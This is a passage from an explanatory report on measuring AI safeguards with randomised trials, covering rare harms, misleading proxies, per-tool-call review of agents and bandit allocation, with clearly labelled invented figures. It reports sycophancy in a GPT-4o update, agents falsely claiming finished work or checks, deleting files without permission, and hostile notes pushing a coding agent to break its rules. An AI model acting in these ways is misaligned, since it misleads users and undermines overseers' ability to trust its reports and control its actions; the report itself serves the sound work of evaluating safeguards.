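| Invented figures | Harms per 10,000, block / review | Requests per arm, 5% test | Requests per arm, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 40 / 30 | 55,000 | 93,000 |
| Help desk | 5 / 8 | 113,000 | 192,000 |
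| Both products, equal traffic | 22.5 / 19 | 265,000 | 450,000 |

The help desk needs twice as many requests as the chat app, even though the relative difference between the safeguards is larger there. Precision depends mainly on the number of harms, and 113,000 help-desk requests lead to only about 57 harms under block and 90 under review. If every rate were ten times lower, each trial would need about ten times as many requests. Pooling the products also increases the number of requests needed, because the effects have opposite signs and partly cancel. A single pooled trial would need 265,000 requests per arm, while two separate trials would need a total of 168,000 per arm and would also show which safeguard works better in each product.

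These figures hold only if requests are independent. If each user or company sends *m* requests, and requests from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many requests. If each chat user sends five risky requests and ρ is 0.1, the chat trial needs 1.4 times as many, or 77,000 per arm. If each company sends the help desk 500 requests and ρ is only 0.01, the factor is about six. The help desk trial would then need 677,000 requests per arm, from about 1,350 companies, and few operators have that many business customers to assign.

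Time is another constraint. If the operator's log of 10,000 risky requests per product took a month to collect, even the simple chat trial would last eleven months. By then, the operator would probably want to replace the model it had frozen for the trial.

### Harms that almost never happen

The operator may see no cases of the rarest harms. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. An operator who sees no harm in *n* requests can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that a harm occurs less than once in a million requests takes about three million requests with no cases.

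A good safeguard can easily fail this test. If its true harm rate is one in two million, its chance of getting through three million requests without a harm is *e*^(−1.5), or 22%. After one harm, the upper bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, so the operator would need about 4.7 million requests in total to bring the bound down to one in a million. The calculation assumes that the operator notices every harm. If it notices only half, it needs twice as many requests.

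Some of the harms that worry developers most occur in a tiny share of traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. A trial would need 550 million messages per arm to collect 55,000 of these. Only the largest products have enough traffic for that, and most of the messages it collected would not end in harm under either safeguard.

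### Proxies, and how they mislead

Operators therefore often measure a proxy, meaning something more common or easier to observe that they expect to rise and fall with the harm. Typical proxies are complaints, user ratings, and a grader's verdict on each reply.

Grading errors increase the sample a trial needs, even when the error rates are the same in both arms. Suppose a grader in the chat-app trial catches every harm but also flags 1% of harmless cases. The arms would then have about 140 and 130 flags per 10,000 requests. The difference is almost unchanged, but the extra noise raises the required sample from 55,000 to about 213,000 per arm. Error rates that differ between arms are a worse problem because they bias the comparison, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. For example, a grader that ignores retries after a refusal will favor block.

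The assistant test shows that a proxy can change a lot while the outcome it stands for barely changes. The new design cut replies that sent users to a human at their own request from 5.60% to 3.08%, and replies that offered a human from 9.56% to 2.49%. But the rate at which users reached a human fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. An operator that used the replies as a proxy for access to human help would have wrongly concluded that access had fallen sharply.

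A proxy can even improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard GPT-4 tutor, a version with safeguards, and no AI tutor among nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. According to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*, the version with safeguards helped students find answers instead of giving them away. Compared with students without AI, those with the standard tutor scored 48% higher on practice exams but 17% lower when they later worked alone. The safeguards largely prevented this loss. Practice scores alone would have made the standard tutor look like a clear success.

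Short trials can also mislead about users' wellbeing, because asking users how they feel after each session could easily miss long-term effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that AI that seeks a relationship with its users lifted their mood temporarily but did not improve their long-term wellbeing. After a month, participants who had discussed emotional issues with AI had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

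### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. An update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

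Before launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts try the model, and ran A/B tests with a small number of users. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage patterns. The A/B results and most of the automated evaluations were positive. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched because the users who had tried the model liked it.

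The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A trial cannot detect a harm it does not measure. Adding more users to OpenAI's A/B test would only have produced a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model. The test was also not an independent check, because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. A model trained to earn approval should do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not it serves users better. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

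OpenAI then decided to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers may notice problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are not a random sample, so their reports cannot replace a trial. Giving testers' impressions more weight seems right, though it is easier to justify in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

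By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in live tests. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to a passage from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. The figures were preliminary, but these tests directly measured sycophancy, which the previous tests had missed.

### Changes that work alone but not together

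The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic, partly by weakening the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

A factorial design tests for such interactions by randomising each change separately. Suppose the chat-app operator is considering review in place of block, and also a warning shown to the user. Two coin flips per user produce four arms:

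| Invented harms per 10,000 requests | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 40 | 34 |
| Review | 30 | 42 |

With block and no warning, the harm rate is 40. Review alone lowers it to 30, and the warning alone lowers it to 34. If the effects added up, using both would lower the rate to 24. Instead it rises to 42, perhaps because moderators relax when they know the user has seen a warning. The interaction is review's effect with the warning minus its effect without it: (42 − 34) − (30 − 40) = 18.

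Detecting this interaction takes about 35,000 requests in each of the four arms. A smaller interaction of 10, the same size as review's effect on its own, would take about 108,000 per arm, or 432,000 in total, compared with 110,000 for the simple trial of block against review. This agrees with the guidelines' rule of thumb that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample of a main effect.

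In a full factorial trial, the number of arms doubles with each added change, so ten changes would need 1,024 arms. It is more practical to test the complete package against the baseline, then test versions that each leave out one suspect change. OpenAI tested the combined GPT-4o model before launch. A factorial trial would have helped only if it had also measured sycophancy.

### Trials with harm as the outcome

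Few published live trials of chatbot safeguards measure harm or something close to it. At least two do, including the tutoring experiment by Bastani and colleagues, where the harm was lost learning.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports the other trial, which ran in 2017 on Koko, a peer-support app with a scripted bot. Koko randomised 39,450 users when they opened their accounts. Classifiers, with help from moderators, later identified 1,580 of them whose posts suggested a crisis. The bot showed all 1,580 a list of crisis services. In the treatment arm, it also asked users how likely they were to use the services, and offered reluctant users short answers to common worries, such as the fear that a call would bring the police.

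Among users who answered a follow-up hours later, 48.9% in the treatment arm said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% in the control arm (*p* = 0.02). Only 41.3% of users answered, and if the rest had used no service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, and its *p*-value would not meet the guidelines' 0.5% threshold. The outcome is also a self-reported proxy, since the trial did not measure whether fewer people hurt themselves. Users' ratings of the bot did not differ significantly between the arms, so a trial that relied on satisfaction would have missed the effect.

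Other studies have only some of the necessary features. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) randomly assigned Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot or not, and found no significant change in toxicity, moderated comments or suspensions. In that study, the chatbot was the safeguard and people were the source of harm. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied warnings about AI risks with 45 chatbot users, but measured their awareness and behavior rather than harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on general-purpose AI and mental health as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

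Developers' own reports mostly measure what the model writes. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of its mental health standards by 65% in recent traffic, but it did not describe this as a randomised comparison. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a safeguard that carries short notes about earlier warning signs into later conversations. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the safeguard improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These tests used simulated high-risk conversations, so OpenAI could not compare later harm among real users.

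## How can interventions be tested inside an agent's run?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps. It calls a tool, such as an order database, looks at the result and decides what to do next. A run is everything the agent does from receiving the task to finishing it. To test whether reviewing tool calls prevents harm, an operator could review every call in half of the runs and none in the other half. The comparison would show whether the reviews help overall, but not which ones prevent harm. If three in every twenty reviews prevent all the harm, the operator would keep doing the other seventeen unnecessarily.

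The records from such a trial help little in finding the three. If reviewers missed some calls, an analyst could compare those with the calls they reviewed. But the original coin flip did not decide which calls they missed, so the comparison can be confounded in the same way as one made from any other log.

### Randomising at every decision

Researchers in mobile health faced this problem with phone apps that prompt people to exercise or stop smoking. An ordinary trial could show that an app worked on average, but not when it should send a prompt. In *Micro-Randomized Trials*, Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues (2015) proposed randomising each participant again at every decision point, that is, each moment when the app could usefully step in.

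Klasnja and colleagues give the example of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. At five times each day, the app had a 40% chance of suggesting some activity, which gives 210 randomised decisions per person over six weeks. The researchers compare the number of steps people take in the hour after each decision, with and without a suggestion. Because each person is observed under both conditions, the trial can be small. They calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation with 80% power, even if people were available for a suggestion only half the time.

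HeartSteps never sends a suggestion to someone who is driving. The trial treats that person as unavailable and leaves those moments out of the comparison. Similarly, an agent's operator may decide not to randomise review of calls that delete customer records. It can review all such calls and randomise review of the rest, but it then learns nothing about how much the compulsory reviews help.

The HeartSteps health trial records a new step count after every decision, but an agent's run often has only one outcome, at the end. If a run contains twenty coin flips, all twenty share the same success or failure. Flipping more coins lets the operator study more kinds of agent step with the same runs, but the operator still needs many runs to measure the effect at any one kind of step precisely.

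### A coin flip at each tool call

Sawarni and colleagues adapted this design to AI agents. One of their experiments used τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles the orders and accounts of simulated customers with 16 tools. Each run went as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call. The test software freezes the proposal and records everything that has happened so far.
2. A fair coin decides between review and direct execution.
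3. If the coin chooses review, a second model, GPT-6 Luna, checks the proposal against the shop's policy and the conversation. It can approve the call, replace it with another, or suggest a question for the customer.
4. The agent carries on, and the software flips the coin again at its next proposal.
5. When the run ends, the software scores whether the agent completed the task.

Let *Y* be the final outcome, *H*ₜ the recorded history just before the coin flip at step *t*, and *A*ₜ the result of the flip, with 1 for review and 0 for direct execution. The history plays the part that context plays in a simpler trial. The effect of one review on the final outcome, which statisticians call a blip, is

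*b*(*h*; π) = E[*Y*ₜ(1; π) − *Y*ₜ(0; π) | *H*ₜ = *h*]

where *Y*ₜ(*a*; π) is the outcome if the operator takes action *a* at step *t* and follows policy π afterwards. The policy has to appear in the definition because the value of a review now depends on what reviewers will do later.

For a group of calls *G*, such as all proposals to cancel an order, Sawarni and colleagues estimate three quantities:

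- **τ(*G*; *g*)** is the average effect of reviewing a call in the group when later reviews stay random. The letter *g* stands for the coin-flipping policy.
- **τ(*G*; 0)** is the average effect of reviewing a call in the group when no later call gets a review.
- **Δ(*G*) = *V*(review only *G*) − *V*(never review)** is the gain from a whole policy, where *V* is the expected outcome if the operator follows that policy from start to finish.

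The first two average over the calls that come up in the randomised runs. An operator choosing a permanent rule needs the third.

### Why single-step effects do not add up

The gain from a policy is not generally the sum of the effects of its reviews, as a small example shows. Its figures are invented and separate from those in the two-setting example. Suppose an agent makes exactly three tool calls in every run, and in 80 of every 10,000 runs it confuses two customers at the start. Reviewing any one of the three calls catches the mistake, but harm follows if nobody reviews any of them.

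| Harms prevented per 10,000 runs (invented) | First call | Second call | Third call | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, later reviews random | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| One review, no later reviews | 80 | 40 | 20 | 140 |
| Actual gain from reviewing all three | | | | 80 |

When later reviews are random, reviewing the first call matters only if both later calls are skipped. This happens a quarter of the time, so the review prevents 20 harms. When there are no later reviews, reviewing the first call prevents all 80 harms. Reviewing the second prevents only 40, because half of the randomised runs have already had a review by then. Adding up the effects across calls gives a total that is too low when later reviews are random and much too high when there are none.

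Reviewing only the first call would prevent all 80 harms with a third of the work. An operator looking at the first row would not see this, because the three calls appear equally valuable there.

Reviews also change what the agent does next. If a reviewer corrects a customer's identity early, several later calls may never happen, while a question to the customer may lead to new ones. Two policies can therefore produce runs with different numbers of calls, so the operator has no fixed list of steps whose effects can be added together.

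### What the coin settles and what needs a model

Estimating the first quantity, τ(*G*; *g*), requires only randomisation. Later reviews in the data were random, so the operator can compare final outcomes after reviewed and unreviewed calls in the same group. Sawarni and colleagues do this with a doubly robust estimator. Because they set the probability of review themselves, bad predictions of the outcome would not bias the estimates.

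In principle, the coin flips also identify the other two quantities, as in off-policy evaluation, but few runs happen to follow the policy in question. With ten calls per run, a run would show what happens without later reviews only if all nine flips after the first call resulted in direct execution. The chance of this is 1 in 512, so only four or five of 2,280 runs would qualify.

Sawarni and colleagues fill the gap with a structural nested mean model, which assumes a shape for the effect. In the retail experiment, they assume that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of 24 features of the history, such as which tool the agent proposes, whether an earlier call failed, and whether a reviewer has already corrected something. The weights can differ between four phases of the run. They estimate the weights for the last phase first, adjust the outcomes for the effects of reviews in that phase,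 and then repeat the process for each earlier phase.

They can then estimate the value of any policy of interest from the randomised runs:

*V*(π) = E[*Y* + Σₜ (π(*H*ₜ) − *A*ₜ) · *b*(*H*ₜ; π)]

Here π(*H*ₜ) is 1 if the policy would review the call and 0 if not. The formula starts from the outcomes of the randomised runs. It then adds the effect of each review that the policy would have made but the coin flip didn't assign, and subtracts the effect of each review that the coin flip assigned but the policy would have skipped.

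In the three-call example, one randomised run in eight gets no review, so the harm rate is 80/8 = 10 per 10,000. To find the rate without any reviews, the operator has to add back the harms that reviews prevent. Reviewing the first call in half of the runs prevents 40 harms. Reviews of the second call prevent another 20 in runs where the first went unreviewed, and reviews of the third prevent 10 in runs where neither earlier call was reviewed. The total is 10 + 40 + 20 + 10 = 80, the correct rate.

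A wrong model can make this estimate wrong. Suppose the operator assumed that reviewing a given call has the same effect whether or not an earlier call was reviewed. Working backwards, it would estimate that each review prevents 20 harms, and that the rate without reviews is 10 + 3 × (20/2) = 40, half the true figure. More data would not correct the error. The models that Sawarni and colleagues use include some information about earlier reviews, but it may not be the right information. The confidence intervals for the second and third quantities are valid only if the model is correct.

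### What the experiments found

Reviewing a call made the retail agent running on GPT-5 nano more likely to complete the task, whether the agent was reading or changing records. Among the individual tools, the benefit was clear for cancelling orders and changing the items in them, but uncertain for changing the payment method.

The team also checked its model against direct trials. They used 2,280 randomised runs to estimate the gains from nine policies, each of which reviewed only one type of call. Then they tested each policy directly in 456 runs. The estimated gains from both methods were positive for all nine policies, and their confidence intervals overlapped in every case. The direct estimate fell inside the model's interval for eight of the nine.

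This is encouraging, and it shows how much one randomised dataset can do, since testing the nine policies directly took 4,104 runs. But the check is not very demanding. If about half of runs succeed, a direct comparison between two sets of 456 runs has a margin of error of roughly 6.5 percentage points, so it could miss an error of several points in the model.

The second experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone. Reviewing calls to the timestamp tool appeared to help more (6.9 points) than reviewing calls to time and calculation tools in general (1.8 points). Both figures are estimates of τ(*G*; *g*), so they don't depend on the model. But their confidence intervals overlap, and the timestamp tool stood out from a long list of tools, so it is uncertain whether reviewing its calls helps more than reviewing calls to the rest of the category. The model-based estimates from this experiment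 should be treated with more caution, because the researchers chose the model's structure after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the intervals don't account for that choice.

A third experiment measured how an agent's vulnerability to hostile messages varied during a run. A coding agent running on Qwen3.5 Flash had several attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, a coin flip determined whether it received a neutral note or a hostile one that encouraged it to break its rules. The hostile notes caused more violations when the agent had few attempts left and when its work was almost complete. They had little or no measurable effect when most of the work was still failing. An operator could use such results to decide where in a run to screen incoming messages most carefully.

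Comparing early steps with late ones is less reliable because only runs that have already failed repeatedly reach the last note, and those runs probably involve harder problems. The coin flip makes agents comparable only with others at the same step. Klasnja and colleagues describe a similar shift in HeartSteps, where people who respond well may already be walking when the next suggestion is due, which excludes them from the comparison.

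All three experiments used benchmarks. In the retail and phone experiments, language models played both the user and the reviewer, and a model doesn't tire after many approvals as a human reviewer might. The agents ran on fairly small models, and Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks might be too easy for more capable ones. Reviews could then matter less, or matter at different steps.

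The analysis also treats the 2,280 retail runs as independent, although they came from only 228 tasks, each repeated ten times. The intervals may therefore be too narrow for an operator who wants to know how review would work on new tasks.

### Agent Arena

Randomised experiments on agents in live use exist, although the best-known one, Agent Arena, compares models rather than safeguards. Arena, a company that ranks AI models based on how visitors to its website use them, launched it on 4 June 2026, according to the company's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The available description of Agent Arena comes from the company itself.

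Agent Arena treats an agent as a set of components, including the main model that chooses which tools to call, the standing instructions and the surrounding software. For each session, the system draws each component at random, independently of the others. It then estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a particular component than with one drawn from a baseline mix, which usually weights the options equally. Because the draws are independent, the same sessions can provide estimates for several components at once. At launch, however, Arena randomised only the main model.

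In one week, Arena counted 128,244 sessions with an average of about 16.5 tool calls each, a far larger scale than that of the benchmark experiments. But the system randomly draws a model only once per session. Like any whole-run trial, it can show that one model serves users better than another, but not at which tool calls the choice of model mattered.

Arena combined five signals into its first ranking:

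| Signal | What it measured at launch |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's final click on a task was approval or disapproval |
| Praise or complaint | Whether messages of praise outnumbered complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after a failed one |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist |

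None of these metrics measures harm directly. The first three depend on what users notice and like. OpenAI's A/B tests had the same weakness, which let a sycophantic version of GPT-4o through. Arena describes "bluffing", in which an agent leaves part of a job undone and presents the result as complete. A user who believed the agent would probably click approve.

Two of the signals also had a statistical flaw. Steerability counted only occasions when a user had corrected the agent, and bash recovery counted only sessions in which a command had failed. Suppose one model needs correcting in 100 of 1,000 sessions and fixes 90 of them, while another needs correcting in 10 of 1,000 and fixes 5. The first model scores 90% and the second 50%, although the first leaves twice as many sessions unfixed. Random assignment makes the two full sets of sessions comparable, but the analysis keeps only the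 sessions that went wrong, and the model affects which sessions those are. Sawarni and colleagues avoid this by defining their groups using only information known before random assignment.

Arena found the problem and changed both measures. Since 30 September, steerability has covered every turn that can be judged, so a model gets credit for needing no correction. On 12 October the company replaced bash recovery with the number of failures per command. It reported that many models changed rank as a result. An operator that chose its model from the earlier scores might therefore have chosen differently a few months later, even if the models had not changed.

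The most relevant safety results come from Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October, which covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims of having finished. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 live sessions and reported that newer generations did better. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have made checks.

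That is useful evidence that such failures happen in ordinary use, but it cannot rule out rare ones. The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model. By the rule of three, a model with no unauthorised deletions in that many sessions could still have a true rate of up to 9 in 10,000. Harms as rare as those at the help desk in the two-setting example could easily be missed.

Arena tested openly dangerous requests offline. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company gave 735 such requests from real conversations to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no network access. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.6% to 44.2%. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing, so a safeguard that checked only the final answer would have been too late to stop that action.

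Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words. Nobody randomised the first move, so requiring agents to write a reply before they act might not reduce compliance. A request that looks harmless may lead a model both to act at once and to comply. An operator could test the requirement in the same sandbox by randomly choosing, at the first proposed tool call, whether to execute the call or make the agent assess the request in writing first.

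## How should traffic shift as evidence arrives?

The trials so far keep the odds of being assigned each safeguard the same throughout. With a fixed split in the chat app, half of all new users would still get block in the tenth month, even if nine months of results favored review. Under adaptive allocation, the operator changes the odds as outcomes arrive, so that fewer people get the safeguard that looks worse. This can prevent harm during the trial, but it makes the data harder to interpret. When harms are rare, the operator can also shift traffic before there is much evidence to justify it.

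### The contextual bandit loop

The usual tool is a contextual bandit. The name comes from a gambler who must choose between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", without knowing how often each pays out. The contextual version adds some information before each choice. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied it to choosing news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. For safeguards, the loop is:

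1. A risky request arrives, and the algorithm reads its context.
2. The algorithm uses past outcomes to choose a safeguard, and the operator observes whether harm follows.
3. The algorithm adds the context, the safeguard and the outcome to its data, and adjusts its future choices.

A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best record, can settle permanently on a worse safeguard because the operator observes harm only under the safeguard chosen. If the first few blocked requests happened to end in harm, the algorithm would stop blocking, and the operator would never learn that those early results were bad luck.

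### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling avoids this by choosing each option as often as that option is likely to be the best. It dates from 1933 and a problem in clinical trials, according to Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. With harm as the outcome, it works as follows:

1. For each safeguard in each context, keep a probability distribution for the harm rate. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). Starting with *a* = *b* = 1 treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.
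2. When a request arrives, draw one harm rate at random from each safeguard's distribution for that context.
3. Apply the safeguard with the lowest draw.
4. Update that safeguard's distribution, adding 1 to *a* if harm followed and 1 to *b* if not.

Suppose the operator has tried each safeguard on 10,000 requests in each product of the two-setting example, and the harm counts match the true rates.

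| Invented figures | Block | Review | Chance that review is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 40 harms, Beta(41, 9,961) | 30 harms, Beta(31, 9,971) | 88% |
| Help desk | 5 harms, Beta(6, 9,996) | 8 harms, Beta(9, 9,993) | 21% |
| Both, ignoring the product | 45 harms, Beta(46, 19,956) | 38 harms, Beta(39, 19,963) | 78% |

For the next chat request, the draws might be 43 per 10,000 for block and 35 for review, and the algorithm would choose review. If the draws were instead 33 and 36, it would choose block. Review has the lower draw about 88% of the time, so it receives about 88% of the next chat requests. This lowers the chat app's expected harm rate from 35 per 10,000 under an even split to 31.2. At the help desk, most requests go to block. Without the context, the algorithm would send 78% of help-desk requests to review, the worse safeguard there.

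If the operator randomises users rather than requests, the new odds should apply only to new users, because moving existing users would mix the effects of both safeguards. Traffic will therefore shift more slowly than the odds.

When harms are rare, the starting distribution can lead to a lopsided traffic split by chance. Before the first harm occurs, a safeguard tried *m* times has the distribution Beta(1, *m* + 1), and the algorithm chooses it over one tried *n* times with probability (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 2). The safeguard that happens to get more requests early on is therefore more likely to get the next one too. After 100 harmless requests, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, and in about a fifth of trials one safeguard has received at least 90 of them. An operator can avoid this imbalance by keeping an even split until a reasonable number of harms have occurred under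 each safeguard, or by starting from a distribution that reflects the baseline's known harm rate.

### LinUCB, for many features

Separate distributions work for two products but not for thousands of combinations of language, account age, topic and conversation length. Li and colleagues proposed LinUCB, which assumes that the expected outcome is a weighted sum of the context's features. It then chooses the option whose outcome could plausibly be the best. Their outcome was a click, so they chose the highest plausible value. With harm as the outcome, the rule becomes: choose the safeguard *a* with the lowest value of

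*x*ᵀ*θ̂*ₐ − α√(*x*ᵀ*A*ₐ⁻¹*x*)

Here *x* lists the request's features and *θ̂*ₐ holds the estimated weights for safeguard *a*, so *x*ᵀ*θ̂*ₐ is the predicted harm rate. The second part, the confidence term, uses the matrix *A*ₐ, which starts as the identity matrix and grows by *xx*ᵀ with every request that receives the safeguard. The term is large when the safeguard has handled few requests like this one, and shrinks as similar requests accumulate. If the only features were two indicators for the product, the term for a chat request would be α/√(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of chat requests the safeguard has handled. Help-desk requests would not change it. If the products also shared a feature, such as the topic, evidence from one would reduce uncertainty in the other.

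The parameter α sets how much weight LinUCB gives to uncertainty. Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on more than 33 million recorded events, in which Yahoo had shown stories at random, and found 12.5% more clicks than with a bandit that ignored context. They warn that the value of α from their theory may be too large in practice, and for rare harms it is far too large. At 95% confidence, the formula gives α ≈ 2.36, so after 10,000 chat requests the confidence term is still 236 per 10,000. The difference between block and review is only 10 per 10,000, and a safeguard would have to handle about 5.6 million requests before the term shrank to that size.

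### Optimism about an untested safeguard

LinUCB is one of a family of methods called optimistic because they judge each option by the best result the data still allow. This is sensible for news, where trying a dull story loses a few clicks. When the outcome is harm, LinUCB picks the safeguard with the lowest plausible harm rate, which favors the one the operator knows least about. A new safeguard starts with a predicted harm rate of zero and a wide confidence term, so it gets the next request.

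LinUCB could cause many extra harms while it tries a new safeguard. Suppose the operator adds a third safeguard to the chat app after 10,000 requests under each of the other two, and the new safeguard's true harm rate is 500 per 10,000. With α at 2.36, LinUCB would send about 1,100 requests in a row to the new safeguard before returning to review. Those requests would lead to about 55 harms, compared with about three under review.

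Thompson sampling is sometimes less optimistic about a new safeguard, depending heavily on the starting distribution. With Beta(1, 1), the third safeguard would at first get only about 3 in 1,000 chat requests, because most of its draws would be very high harm rates. With Beta(1, 249), whose mean of 40 per 10,000 matches the harm rate for block, it would at first get about half. Both choices are easy to defend as neutral, yet they expose very different numbers of people to an untested safeguard. It is better for the operator to cap that number explicitly, as part of its safety limits.

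### QueryBandits

*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test on language models. Its method, QueryBandits, tries to reduce hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) by rewriting users' questions before the model answers. It chooses among five rewrites: paraphrasing the question, simplifying it, resolving vague references, adding detail and defining terms. The context is 17 yes-or-no features of the question, such as whether it needs specialist knowledge. GPT-4o writes the answer, and the bandit receives a score that combines a model's judgment of correctness (60%) with two measures of overlap with the reference answer (30% and 10%).

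The researchers ran this on 13 question-answering benchmarks, arranged into 16 scenarios with about 1,050 questions each.

| Method | Uses context | Average accuracy | Questions scoring higher than without a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | – | 68.1% | – |
| Always simplify | No | 68.2% | 50.1% |
| Thompson sampling | No | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| EXP3, a bandit built for changing payoffs | No | 75.6% | 86.5% |
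| EXP3, linear version | Yes | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| LinUCB | Yes | 76.3% | 86.9% |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | 76.6% | 87.5% |

Choosing the rewrite adaptively clearly helped, while no fixed rewrite did much better than leaving questions unchanged. Always adding detail reduced accuracy to 61.9%. The benefit of context is less certain. It raised Thompson sampling's accuracy by 4.4 points, but the best method with context beat the best one without it by only one point. EXP3 did better on average without context than with it, although Cho and colleagues state that all contextual bandits outperformed the others on every dataset.

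The questions were also unusually favorable to rewriting, because the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o answered correctly in their original form but got wrong in one to three of five reworded versions. On the original benchmark questions, rewriting rarely improved accuracy, and the contextual methods mostly settled on not rewriting. No live users took part, and every answer was scored immediately against a known correct answer. An operator measuring harm has neither immediate scores nor known correct answers. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) similarly warns that researchers in the wider field often test exploration methods in simplified settings, and that the results may not carry over to safety-critical ones.

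### Why ordinary averages become biased

Adaptive allocation makes safeguards look more harmful than they are. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved the equivalent result for measures where higher is better. A safeguard that does badly early on by chance gets less traffic, so there is little new data to correct its average, whereas one that does well by chance gets more traffic, which moves its average back towards the true value. The proof covers greedy algorithms and common optimistic methods, and Nie and colleagues extend it to Thompson sampling.

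A small example from the paper, restated in terms of harm, shows the size of the effect. Two safeguards each lead to harm half the time. The operator tries each once, then gives a third request to whichever did better, or to the first if they tied. On average, the observed harm rate for each safeguard is 56.25%, rather than the true 50%.

The bias is usually much smaller in a long trial. Suppose the chat app splits 20,000 requests evenly, then sends 90% of the next 20,000 to the safeguard with fewer harms. Block's average would be too high by about 0.4 per 10,000 and review's by about 0.3. Chance errors would be several times larger.

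Misleading confidence intervals are a more serious problem. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) simulated trials of three options with a form of Thompson sampling. When the options were equal or nearly so, standard intervals around the averages missed the true values far too often. An operator relying on such intervals might report a difference between two equally good safeguards.

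### Harms that arrive late

Bandit algorithms usually assume that each outcome arrives before the next decision, but a blocked user may take weeks to find a wording that gets past the block. Suppose all of review's harms in the chat app are visible immediately, while half of block's take a month to appear. After 10,000 requests under each safeguard, the operator has counted 30 harms for review and 20 for block. Thompson sampling would then send about 92% of the next requests to block, compared with 12% if all 40 of block's harms were visible. Most users would receive the worse safeguard for the month it takes the missing harms to appear.

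Delays before harms appear can bias the comparison even when they are the same for both safeguards. As traffic moves to review, review's requests become more recent on average, so a smaller share of their harms has had time to appear. Review then looks safer than it is and gets even more traffic.

The operator can prevent both errors by counting a request only after a fixed waiting period, the same for every safeguard and long enough for most harms to appear. But the algorithm then reacts late, so if the wait is a month and the trial lasts three months, adapting offers little advantage over a fixed split. A faster proxy, such as a grader's verdict on the first reply, would shorten the wait but miss harm from later retries.

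### Drift that looks like an effect

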